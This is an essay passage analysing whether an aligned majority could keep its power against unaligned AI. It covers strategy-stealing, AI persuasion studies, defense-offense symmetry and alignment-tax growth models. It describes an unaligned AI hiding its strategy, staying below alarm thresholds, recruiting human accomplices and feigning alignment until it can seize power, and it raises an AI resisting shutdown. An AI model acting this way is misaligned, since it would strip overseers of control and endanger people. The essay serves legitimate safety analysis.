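Adding a dollar to every player's payoff and then dividing all the payoffs by five turns Armstrong's game into a unit-sum game. The three players, who are 60% of the total, then get exactly half. Taylor's theorem guarantees them that share, so her figure for 60% can't be improved. Versions with more colours show the same for larger majorities. With ten colours and 29 players, a coalition of 19 has almost two thirds of the players but still gets only half.

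Two of the three players could copy the pair by choosing one colour each, and those two would then do exactly as well as the pair. But the third has no partner and loses a dollar whichever colour she picks. Her teammates may be tempted to drop her, because they would do better if they stopped sharing her losses. A real coalition of governments or companies could break up for the same reason.

These games are contrived, and the majority doesn't always lose them. With seven players and two colours, a team of four can beat a team of three, because four players can form two complete pairs. Armstrong's result limits what symmetry alone can guarantee. It doesn't show that a 60% majority would probably lose ground in the real world, where few contests put people at a disadvantage for choosing what most others choose. For an aligned side with 95% or 99% of the power, symmetry guarantees only slightly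 less than its current share.

### Christiano's assumption

Taylor's game has fixed rules and a short list of actions, so applying her result to the future requires a further premise. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture "a similar amount of flexible influence". If that holds and unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, humans could divide into 99 groups that each do as well as the AI, and they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

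Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it. Money, computers and land are flexible, whereas paperclips are useful only to someone who wants paperclips. Christiano asks for flexible influence because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. An aligned AI can gather resources for its owners now, and they can take a century, or a thousand years, to decide how to use them.

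The requirement also means that some strategies aren't worth copying. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 10% of the world's power and turns all of it into paperclips. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's argument, points out that humanity has lost 10% of its influence over the future, but the paperclips don't help the AI take any of the other 90%. To do that, it would have to gain more power, and methods of gaining power are the most likely to work for other owners too.

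Christiano believes the assumption mainly because people and organisations today get their way largely by controlling resources. He writes that an aligned AI could exactly copy most ways of gathering resources, except that the money would go into a different bank account. An AI could also gain influence by helping others who share its values. The aligned side can copy this as long as its values are at least as common as the other side's, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the other way round.

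He also thinks that human decisions have little effect on the total resources available in the long run, unless they cause extinction. Most of the resources a civilisation could ever use are around distant stars, and a delay of a few decades in reaching them matters very little over billions of years. The main question is then who gets how much, as in Taylor's game. He also expects groups with different aims to reach efficient bargains eventually, because otherwise they would all prefer some other arrangement, though he admits that bargaining can fail.

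Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason from, provided one then looks at each possible failure separately, but he doesn't claim that it is strictly true and says there is no clean argument for it. His counterexample is a parliament with obscure procedural rules, where a clever manoeuvre might favour one set of values and be useless to anyone else. He also lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers the failure to align AI the most important. If every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who want paperclips and a terrible one for everybody else. Some of his critics have looked at the same list and concluded that the assumption is false.

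Part of this disagreement is about what the assumption is for. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai suggested that Christiano was really proposing the goal of doing research to make the assumption true. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing works, this AI design would turn out fine", but he agreed that the goal needed its own name. Dai also noticed that people used the term for two claims. The narrower claim is that humans can capture their fair portion of flexible influence, and the broader one adds that doing so would lead to an acceptable future. Someone could accept only the narrower claim, for instance because they expect people to waste the influence they keep.

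### From the theorem to the world

Taylor's proof applies directly only if the aligned majority knows its rival's policy, can carry it out, and plays by the same rules.

An outnumbered AI has a strong incentive to hide its strategy. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares it to a hedge fund that keeps its trading methods secret from competitors. Taylor remarks that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her proof partly avoids this problem because each aligned group needs to coordinate its random choices only among as many players as the opponent has, so the whole majority doesn't have to share one secret. The majority still has to learn the opponent's policy, which is hard when the opponent is small and secretive.

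The majority might not need to spy if it understood the game completely, including the value of X. Taylor's theorem shows that it has a good enough reply to every policy the rival might use. In games with a finite number of actions, John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the majority also has a single policy, possibly a random one, that does at least as well against all of them. So a majority that knew enough about the world could keep its share without knowing anything about its rival's plans. But like the first player in Hex, the majority would know that a good policy exists and still have to find it, in a far more complicated game. It would probably also need to keep its choices secret on a much larger scale.

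Aligned superintelligence would help the majority most in matching the minority's strategy. Telling a mediocre investor to do whatever makes the most money doesn't help her, but a brilliant investor may need no other instruction. Similarly, an aligned AI about as capable as its rival might think of the rival's strategies by itself, while a noticeably less capable one would have to copy them and might not understand what it saw.

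A majority that knows the minority's strategy may still be unable to carry it out. Knowing that the Go program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of possible moves doesn't enable a person to play like AlphaGo. A hedge fund that learns that its competitor trains a machine learning model on past prices gains little if it has no engineers who can build one, but if it obtained the competitor's code and data, it could run them. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* concludes that the majority needs less skill when its knowledge is more detailed, and describes providing such knowledge as one purpose of interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside AI systems. People who could learn a rival AI's strategy by examining its internal workings could use that strategy for their own ends.

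Taylor also doubts that copying would be as simple outside her game, where an action is the same for everyone who takes it. In the world, the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. An AI that controls a desert might cover it with solar panels, but a group that controls a stretch of Norwegian coast would gain little by doing the same. The group should presumably copy something more general, such as "build whatever produces the cheapest energy here". Taylor therefore suggests treating an action as a rule for turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But the group can't observe the rule itself, only solar panels in a desert, which fit many different rules, and she says it isn't obvious how to work out which one to copy.

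The aligned side could copy how its rival thinks instead of what it does, using the same methods of search and planning in its own circumstances. That might solve the problem of the desert and the coast, but it requires much more knowledge of the rival than the aligned side could get by watching its behaviour from outside.

Finally, the rules have to be the same for both sides. Taylor's players all act at once, but a majority that copies what it has seen moves second. In mirror Go, the second player copies in this way, answering each stone with one on the diagonally opposite point. This can work for a while, but the board has only one central point, and an opponent who plays for it can break the pattern. An unaligned AI might similarly take something there is only one of, or strike before anybody can copy it. It might also grow so much faster than its imitators that they never catch up, or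 hold values that make it a better competitor, which Joe Carlsmith fears could happen even after people have solved alignment.

### Keeping a share and staying alive

The shares in a unit-sum game add up to 1 whatever the players do, so the game can't represent the destruction of resources, and the theorem guarantees nothing about how much there is to share. Suppose the world's resources are worth 100 units before a war and 10 after it. If the aligned side holds 9.9 of the 10, it has kept its 99% share, as the theorem guarantees, even if the war killed most of the people its AI systems were working for.

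Taylor was aware of this limit. In her post about the coloured sun, she says that humans' portion of the universe should roughly match their portion of power at the time of space colonisation, provided that nothing like a severe nuclear winter has stopped everyone from colonising space. She set such problems aside because she expected them to be easier to deal with after the problem of power. That was reasonable given that she wanted to know who would control the distant future. But people who hope that aligned AI will protect them usually also want to survive the next few decades, and they could die even if a strategy preserves their side's influence.

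The theorem also applies to an unaligned majority, so if unaligned systems ever held 99% of the world's power, they could keep their share by copying our strategy.

### Stopping the minority

Christiano points out that a large coalition can simply stop a minority from doing something bad, so the aligned side doesn't have to rely on copying. If people who want to stay alive hold 99% of the world's power and discover an AI preparing an engineered plague, making their own plague wouldn't help them, but they can shut the AI down. Some strategies that a majority can't copy would therefore be less damaging than they seem, because the majority would stop the minority before it could finish carrying them out.

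Taylor also describes a game in which all the players pick a number from a long list, and those who pick the most popular number split the prize. A coalition with more than half the players can secretly agree on a random number, which guarantees that it will be the most popular. If the list has a thousand numbers, each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the right one, and all the outsiders together can expect at most 0.1% of the prize. In a game like this, 60% of the players can take almost everything, whereas in Armstrong's game they get only half. We therefore can't predict much from a majority's size without knowing which kind of game it is playing.

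Stopping an unaligned minority takes more cooperation than copying its strategy. Ninety-nine aligned groups could each copy an unaligned rival's strategy without speaking to one another, but to shut the rival down, they would have to agree that it was dangerous and let somebody act against it. They would also have to know it existed, and an AI that controlled 1% of the world's resources would probably start by hiding from the groups that controlled the other 99%.

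## What can an unaligned side do that an aligned side cannot copy?

Two superintelligences with identical computers and equal intelligence could still have different options if one has people to look after. *The strategy-stealing assumption* lists eleven ways copying might fail. Six are relevant to defense: people have to stay alive, other agents can change what people want, some ideas are more persuasive than others, reckless agents can take chances that careful ones can't, agents with simple goals may cooperate more easily, and people want to spend resources on things other than the distant future. The other five are a failure to align AI at all, threats, changes in values between generations, institutions with their own aims, and possible strange effects if some civilisations like ours exist in simulations.

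Christiano attaches no probabilities to these, only rough judgments of how much each one worries him. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden traced several of them to the fact that people don't only want influence. They also want to survive and to stay in touch with the rest of the world without going insane, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't have to provide for either.

### People have to stay alive

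An AI that wants paperclips could release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on without endangering what it cares about, because it can store its whole goal on any computer. An AI that does what its owner wants needs her alive, both because she wants to live and because she is the only complete source of information about what she wants. Christiano points out that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only while the human is there to ask.

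He replies that machines have weaknesses too, since they rely on complicated infrastructure, which may be easier or harder to destroy than the ecosystems people rely on. As a last resort, he suggests, the defenders could put people into cold storage and revive them after the danger has passed. He thinks this is workable, though most people would hate it, and that it will almost certainly never be necessary.

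The second reply, freezing people to protect them, has two problems. Nobody has yet revived a frozen person, and frozen people can't give orders. An AI that merely obeys its owner would have to fight for years without instructions, so cold storage is much better suited to an AI that already shares its owner's values. Whether defenders could protect people without freezing them depends more on biology and engineering than on strategy.

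### Changing what people want

An attacker who can't break into an obedient AI could try to change its owner's mind instead. If the AI does whatever she wants, this would have the same effect as reprogramming it. Christiano considers persuasion easier to defend against than physical attack in one way, because she could stop talking to anyone except under tightly controlled conditions. But he suspects this would be a greater sacrifice, since people might live fairly happily behind walls that keep out everything dangerous, while few would agree to stop talking to each other.

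The owner could also tell her AI in advance to ignore any order she gives after a suspicious conversation. But the AI would have to distinguish manipulation from an honest change of mind, and it might ignore her orders when she really had learned something new.

Some ideas may also be easier to persuade people of than others. Christiano imagines a world in which it is easier to talk people into a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than into complicated and subtle values. People who hold the simple ideology can then gain influence through persuasion in a way that nobody else can copy. He ranks this problem above both forms of human fragility because it matters even before powerful AI exists.

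He doesn't object to every such change, since his own views come from generations of people persuading each other. But if someone ran a brute-force search for an argument that made people want a complex universe, he wouldn't accept the result just because the argument had worked.

Aligned AIs can argue back against unaligned ones that try to manipulate people, and may outnumber them. This helps only if good arguments have some advantage over bad ones, or if people can learn to spot manipulation. There is some experimental evidence on both.

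### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

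The human experts were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and they had good reason to try hard. The researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
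| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During about eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

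In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to about 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

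The importance of speed is mostly good news for defenders, because an aligned AI can write as fast as an unaligned one, but the findings on accuracy are worse for them. People changed their minds more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. A persuader willing to invent facts can keep making claims when an honest one might run out. This fits Christiano's worry about lopsided persuasion, although Hackenburg and colleagues didn't directly compare honest persuaders with dishonest ones.

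### Helping people resist

A short warning can make people harder for an AI to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short notice explaining that people can instruct such systems to persuade and that the answers may be one-sided. The notice cut the change in their views by about 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the AI would take gave no significant extra protection. The study has not yet gone through peer review.

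Warnings may work less well against an AI that presents evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI couldn't use facts and counterarguments. Warned people may discount one-sided advocacy but still accept good evidence or, less hopefully, they may accept anything that looks like evidence. The experiment can't settle which is true because the AI was mostly arguing for the truth.

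A second AI that watches the conversation is a closer model of aligned AI protecting people. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested one on 150 people who were planning a trip and preparing a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without help, and 53.7% when the watchdog warned them at the moment of manipulation. Three other versions, which briefed people in advance or made them write a response, had no significant effect. Four fifths of the participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them much better at noticing manipulation. These results are tentative because each group had only about thirty people.

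*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect, but under unrealistic conditions. Its 488 participants asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging them towards risky investments. The participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim, but only 3.3 points when labels on its messages named each trick and the motive behind it. The labels came from the manipulator's own plan, which no real defender would see. When the researchers asked an AI to identify the tricks from the text alone, it barely agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

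These studies show that AI can beat the best people tested at shifting strangers' opinions in short text chats, which is a long way from the superhuman persuasion that matters for takeover. Small choices may be easier to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of people picked a sponsored book when an AI was persuading them, compared with 20% expected from random choice. But none of this shows that an AI could talk a suspicious guard into handing over a weapon, or an owner into giving up control of her AI. However, a superintelligence might have years to work on one person and know everything about her. The manipulators in these experiments also followed fixed instructions, whereas a capable attacker would train its own to get past the warnings.

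How much protection is enough depends on what the attacker needs. If an AI is trying to sway voters, halving its influence would be a great success. Halving helps much less if the AI needs only one accomplice. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to help, and the AI approaches 5,000 people. It has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one accomplice, and a warning that halves each person's chance of agreeing lowers this only to about 92%.

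Requiring two people to approve anything dangerous helps far more. If the attacker had to win over both members of a particular pair, and their weaknesses were independent, its chance of succeeding with at least one of 5,000 pairs would be about 0.5%. Defenders may therefore gain more from rules about who can authorise what than from making each person harder to fool.

### Taking bigger risks

An agent that doesn't mind destroying the world can use technologies that others avoid as too dangerous. It can also make commitments that give it an advantage in bargaining but might ruin part of the universe if somebody refuses to give in.

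Even an agent that minds the risk of destroying everything may have good reason to gamble if it has few resources. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources can take a risk that has a 95% chance of doubling its share and a 5% chance of destroying everything. Its expected share rises from 1% to 1.9%. The side with the other 99% can't copy this, because it has only 1% left to win. Even if winning the same gamble gave it everything, its expected share would fall from 99% to 95%. Finnveden adds that small groups have less reason to help prevent extinction, since they benefit from the larger groups' efforts anyway.

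Christiano doesn't consider recklessness a big problem. He thinks it is much easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on current technology and could change, and that he could easily be wrong even about the present.

Wei Dai replied that the list should also include deliberate extinction, because some people would like to end all life in order to end suffering, and they could build an AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage and that the case might deserve its own entry. A majority can't usefully copy this strategy, so it has to stop anyone who tries it.

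### Cooperating more easily

Two AIs with explicit goals might find it easy to join forces. If one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, they can agree on a ratio and put everything they own into making both. People who don't yet know what they want can't write down a compromise like that. They need institutions to decide later, which can waste a lot of effort. An unaligned coalition with 1% of the world's resources might therefore use them more efficiently than any of 99 human groups with 1% each.

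According to Christiano, the damage can't be larger than the efficiency that such a coalition gains, and good institutions would shrink it. If the coalition were twice as productive as everybody else, it would have about 2% of the world's effective resources instead of 1%. (If it also grew faster every year, the difference would build up.)

Christiano also suggests ways for people to compete. They could share what they produce together and bargain afterwards about how to use it, or let members vote to forbid certain uses. They could also hold a lottery in which, for example, a hundred people each put one unit of resources into a pot and one of them wins it all. Everyone's expected share stays the same, but a single owner controls the pot and doesn't have to bargain with anyone over it. They could postpone the draw until they are wiser, and agree on what the winner may do before anyone knows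 who it is. With these tools, Christiano doesn't expect coordination to be a big problem.

Dai was less sure, objecting that coordination could be hard even in the long run and citing the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. The lottery seems better suited to dividing up distant galaxies than to running a defense, because few governments would stake their armies on a draw. But unaligned AIs may not find cooperation easy either. Training leaves today's AI systems with tendencies that nobody can translate into a clear list of goals. If that remains true, two unaligned AIs would have trouble proving to each other what they want.

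### Spending on the present

People use most of their resources to live well now. Christiano imagines an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources that spends everything on influencing the future, while people with the other 99% spend only a tenth of theirs on it. If the world has 100 units in total, the AI invests 1 unit and people invest 9.9:

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2%

The AI's share of long-run influence is then about 9%, which Christiano rounds to 10%. It has gained ninefold without taking anything from anyone.

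He regards this as a one-time loss. Afterwards, the 9.9 units can grow as fast as the AI's one unit, so the AI's share should stay at about 9%, and the majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savings. But this assumes that people don't spend any of the invested tenth or its growth. If investments grow by 10% a year, and people spend a tenth of that growth while the AI spends nothing, their wealth grows by only 9% a year and the AI's 1 unit would catch up with their 9.9 after about 250 years. If they spent nine tenths of the growth, the AI would catch up after about 27 years.

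People may also object to some ways of gaining resources, and an AI without scruples could get ahead by using them. Dai's example is an AI whose best strategy involves creating huge numbers of suffering minds inside its computers. The AI might even choose such a strategy so that decent people couldn't copy it, although Christiano isn't sure this is possible. He accepts that strong scruples would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority could agree to crush anyone who lacked them.

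Overall, he expects these effects to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he isn't confident. Carlsmith takes the problem more seriously. He fears that "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake, could outcompete values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering.

In an immediate war, people could cut their consumption and put far more than a tenth of their resources into defense, as countries have done in past wars. An AI that gained its share slowly and peacefully might never give them a reason to do so.

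### Strategies that people don't understand

Dai's main objection is that an AI that defers to its users inherits their mistakes, and people make many compared with an ideal strategist. An unaligned AI doesn't defer to users and can exploit the mistakes of AIs that do. One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy. An AI that acts only on plans its users understand can't use the best strategies, even when it has thought of them.

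He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. He might know that his opponent was getting into better positions, but his only remedy would be to let an AI of his own choose all his moves and play directly to win. He would lose if he kept telling that AI how to play.

Christiano replied that the owner can give her AI higher-level instructions than "start a car company." She can tell it to make money and keep her in control of it, or to acquire influence she can use later for whatever she wants. The AI can then search for good strategies itself instead of copying its rival's moves.

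He also said that the AI should follow her preferences on reflection, meaning roughly what she would want if she thought it through. She can't always tell whether she is still in control of a complicated situation, so her wish to stay in control has to mean what she would count as control if she understood it. If she would expect the resources that rival AIs are gathering to be more useful than her own, her AI would serve her better by gathering the same ones.

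Christiano expected a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people to be right on average when it departs from what its owner says. His critics doubted that an AI could do this and still be safe. Issa Rice, another commenter, objected that people would change their minds about many things on reflection, so an owner may well dislike what her AI does based on what she would want after reflecting. Dai asked what would happen if she tried to switch the AI off, since it might resist if it believed she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano said people might want to make AI always accept correction, to be safe, even if they wouldn't choose that on reflection.

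That would restore the off switch but also bring back some of Dai's problem, because an owner who can always overrule her AI can overrule it by mistake. Dai also objected that the AI would have to learn how its owner would want to reflect, and start from an accurate picture of her mind. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said the main way to fail seemed to be building one that isn't.

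His answer is convincing for an AI that already understands very well what people would want, but much less so for the kind of AI Barak prefers, which follows a written specification and leaves the large decisions to people. The owner of such an AI can ask other AIs to check a plan, so she needn't understand every step. But checking takes time, and she may still reject a plan that would have saved her.

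## How large a lead would the aligned side need?

An aligned side that loses time to such checks could still win if it started far enough ahead. It could be ahead in capability, resources or time, and a lead in one doesn't always come with a lead in the others.

A side leads in capability if its best system plans, invents or writes code better than anything its rival has. It leads in resources if it has more computers, factories and money for its systems to use. A thief who copies a company's best model immediately matches the company in capability, but the company may be able to run ten thousand copies for each one of his. A small laboratory that discovers a better training method could have the best system but very few computers to run it on.

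A side that reaches a given level of capability first has a lead in time, which it can use to prepare before its rival gets there. But it can easily waste that time. Windows on Theory gives the example of MD5, a method of computing short digital fingerprints for files. Researchers knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

### Complete domination

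Barak's claim that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence is mainly about resources. As a first approximation, he measures intelligence in units of computing power, so the side with far more computers also has far more intelligence. He later explained that he had in mind a ratio like that between the United States and North Korea, where one side completely dominates the other. He didn't make the same claim for a ratio like that between the American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

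Barak accepts that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would change the ratio needed for safety. But he argues that it can't multiply the attackers' power infinitely, so a large enough majority should still be safe. He also expects the difficulty of an attack to rise faster than the damage. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He therefore thinks wiping out humanity would be extremely hard.

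Even if the required ratio is finite, it can be larger than any lead the defenders will ever have. Barak guessed that 5,000 biologists trying to foresee and prevent attacks would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible. A critic, who also had no measurements, replied that some engineered bacteria might give attackers an advantage of well over a hundred to one, in which case 5,000 defenders would be too few.

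The evidence from terrorism is also weaker than it looks. Terrorists may rarely kill thousands at once because it wouldn't serve their goals much better than killing dozens, so their record doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker determined to kill that many.

An unaligned AI could also win without killing everyone. Suppose it controls 0.1% of the world's resources, a 999-to-1 disadvantage. It launches a surprise attack that destroys 99.95% of what everyone else has and leaves its own resources intact. The survivors are left with about 0.05% of the original total, half as much as the AI, which can then outgrow them without having to hunt them down.

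Barak also argues that a lead in resources would give people time to prepare for dangerous technologies. He expects aligned superintelligences to discover any such technology first, as long as they dominate the unaligned ones. He therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that civilisation will be devastated by default once technology reaches a certain level. Bostrom's argument depends on governments having little capacity for prevention. Barak counters with the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments mobilised quickly and imposed harsh restrictions.

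Still, a dominant side won't make every discovery first. Suppose each side's chance of finding a technology first equals its share of the world's research. An aligned side with 99% of the research would have a 99% chance of finding any given technology first, but over fifty dangerous technologies, the unaligned side would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one first. Its chance would be higher if it worked only on weapons while most of the aligned side's researchers worked on medicine or cheaper energy.

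The aligned side's lead in a fight also shrinks if it uses much of its computing power for other things. If it has 99% of the world's computing power but uses only a twentieth of that for defense, and the unaligned side uses its whole 1% for attack, the effective ratio is about 5 to 1. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and other protective work at all times. He thinks monitoring AI systems may take more computing power than the systems use to do their work.

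Barak doubts that attackers would gain much from being more intelligent. He thinks more intelligence would often have helped the defenders most in Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and the October 7 attack on Israel. The attackers might not have attacked if they had predicted the results better, since such attacks usually failed to advance their aims. This is a good reason to expect fewer foolish attacks from a superintelligence, but if it did attack, it would probably have worked out that it was likely to win.

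All of this assumes that most superintelligences are aligned. Critics point out that AI systems are much more alike than people are, because a successful system can be copied onto most of the available computers. If one training method produced most of the world's systems and had a hidden fault, they could all be unaligned, and a 99-to-1 lead could become a 99-to-1 disadvantage. The comparison with North Korea leaves out this risk, because the American and North Korean armies have no common origin that could give them the same fault.

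### Can weak AI guard against strong AI?

A large lead in resources may not help if the defenders' systems can't do what the attackers' systems can. A thousand amateur chess players who vote on every move will probably still lose to a grandmaster.

In *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, Chris van Merwijk proposes that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the unaligned systems it defends against. Given the same resources as an attacker, it should be able to do all the damage the attacker could. He applies this to AI that has to protect humanity indefinitely without crippling humanity's future. Destroying every advanced computer might also keep people safe from superintelligence, but it would cripple that future. The defender may need more or less of each capability than the attacker, and it may need extra ones, such as the ability to track suspects.

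Van Merwijk says he hasn't argued for the thesis properly and that it may be too strong, but he describes several mechanisms that could make it true. One is that attackers and defenders need the same understanding of the world. A hacker and a security engineer both have to know how operating systems and networks work, so either could do the other's job if their goals changed. Another is that when a single successful attack would be disastrous, defenders have to look for weaknesses themselves rather than wait for attackers to reveal them.

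Even a very lopsided conflict can contain evenly matched fights. An occupying army and the guerrillas resisting it differ in size and aims, but when soldiers from the two sides meet, both groups need to shoot accurately and work together. Similarly, an aligned AI might have to outwit an unaligned one within a single computer network, where the thousands of other data centers that the aligned AI's owners have are of little use.

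He also gives an exception. An attacker has to find one weakness, while a defender has to make sure there are none. Defenders can sometimes do this with a general measure that rules out a whole class of weaknesses. His example is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software has certain properties and takes very different skills from hacking.

Some exceptions are simpler. A guard can cut the power to a data center without being as clever as the AI running inside it. In the story of LogiCore-7, two fairly simple alarms exposed the dangerous system. Barak argues that someone can get a forbidden answer out of an AI by succeeding once, but must succeed with every question to avoid detection. The symmetry thesis is therefore more convincing for resistance, once an unaligned system has its own power supply and factories, than for prevention. Even for prevention, simple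 alarms may not be enough, since a much more intelligent system could work out what they measure and stay below the threshold.

If van Merwijk is right, people can't stay safe by building only weak AI to guard against strong AI. They would have to build defenders capable of causing a catastrophe, and if one of these only appeared to be aligned, they would have built an attacker.

### How growth changes a lead

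A lead that is large enough today may not stay large enough. Suppose the aligned side has 99 units of resources and the unaligned side has one. If both double every year, they will have about 101,000 and 1,000 units after ten years. Both sides will be much more powerful, but the ratio will still be 99 to 1.

The aligned side may grow more slowly, however, because of the alignment tax, which is the capability, speed or money that people give up to make a system aligned. For example, they might test a new model for months before using it, have humans approve its plans, or forbid it to make money in harmful ways.

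A tax that people pay only once does limited damage. If it costs the aligned side a fifth of its resources but doesn't slow its later growth, the ratio falls from 99 to 1 to about 79 to 1 and then stays there. A tax on growth is much more dangerous because its effects accumulate. Suppose the unaligned side doubles every 12 months and the aligned side every 15. The unaligned side has to make up a factor of 99, or about 6.63 doublings, and it gains a sixtieth of a doubling every month:

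6.63 ÷ (1/12 − 1/15) ≈ 398 months ≈ 33 years

If the doubling times are 4 and 5 months, the tax is proportionally the same, but the two sides reach parity after about 11 years.

Parity matters only if attack and defense cost the same. If the attacker needs fewer resources than the defender, the danger comes earlier:

| Resources the attacker needs, compared with the defender | Doubling every 12 and 15 months | Doubling every 4 and 5 months |
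|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 16.5 years | 5.5 years |
| The same | 33 years | 11 years |
| Three times as much | 41 years | 14 years |

Most importantly, this model leaves out the majority's ability to intervene early. After ten years of the slower growth, the aligned side would still outweigh its rival 25 to 1 and could use that advantage to shut the rival down or take away its computers. With the faster growth, the ratio would be only about 1.5 to 1, so governments that took a decade to agree on what to do could lose nearly all of the aligned side's lead.

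The model also assumes that growth can continue for a very long time. In either case, the unaligned side would have to double its resources about 33 times to reach parity, ending with roughly a hundred million times what the whole world had at the start. Both sides may run out of energy, materials or space long before that. The tax could also fall as people get better at alignment, and then the aligned side would lose ground more slowly or not at all.

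Barak expects people to want to pay for alignment, because AI that doesn't do what its users want isn't very useful. His critics agree that this holds for failures users can see. But an AI waiting for a chance to seize power could be extremely helpful until the chance came, so customers might pay just as much for a system that only seemed aligned. Competition would then reward companies for fixing visible faults but give them little reason to look for hidden ones.

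Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, worries that the most ruthless actor may be the first to expand at full speed. Several governments and companies might own superintelligences that can build factories which build more factories. Decent owners would be reluctant to turn the Moon into an industrial site, let alone the Earth, or to upset the world's balance of power. Somebody without these scruples could start immediately, perhaps in secret somewhere remote. Herd is mainly thinking of misused AI, but an unaligned system could do the same.

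A late start can set the aligned side back far more than an alignment tax. Suppose the ruthless side starts with 1 unit and everyone else has 99. If only the ruthless side grows, it will overtake the others in less than seven years by doubling every year, or in a little over two by doubling every four months. Now suppose the others respond after three years and then grow just as fast. If the ruthless side has doubled every year, they will still lead by about 12 to 1 and can fight with a large advantage. If it has doubled every four months, it will already be about five times as large as all of them together.

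One reply to Herd is that both sides can grow exponentially, and the ruthless side would probably start with far fewer resources. This is a good answer if the majority notices the expansion quickly and is willing to respond. The expansion also gets harder to hide as it grows, since factories need materials and give off heat. Herd says the dynamics are complex and the answer is unknown.

The analysis so far assumes that each side's doubling time stays the same. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin points out that faster-than-exponential growth would be more dangerous, because even a small lead would widen. Such growth could happen if better AI did better AI research, which led to still faster progress.

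Suppose one project starts with 100 units and another with 110, and their growth rates rise in proportion to their size, starting at 10% and 11% a year. The larger project is 22% ahead after five years and 83% ahead after eight. After nine years it is eleven times as large. (The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, so no real project could follow it for long.)

In such a world, having most of the total resources wouldn't be enough for the aligned side. Suppose 99 aligned projects had 100 units each and one unaligned project had 110. After nine years, the aligned projects together would still outweigh the unaligned one by 9 to 1, but a month later the unaligned project would be larger than all of them combined. The aligned projects could prevent this by sharing their research so that they grew like one very large project, but competing companies and governments may refuse.

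Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which someone discovers nanotechnology, a much better algorithm or a way to increase computing power a hundredfold. The hundredfold increase alone would cancel a 99-to-1 lead in computing power. He thinks whoever made the first such discovery could quickly find the other possible improvements and take over everything. He doubts that many projects would stay close together under such unpredictable conditions.

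### How quickly capabilities spread

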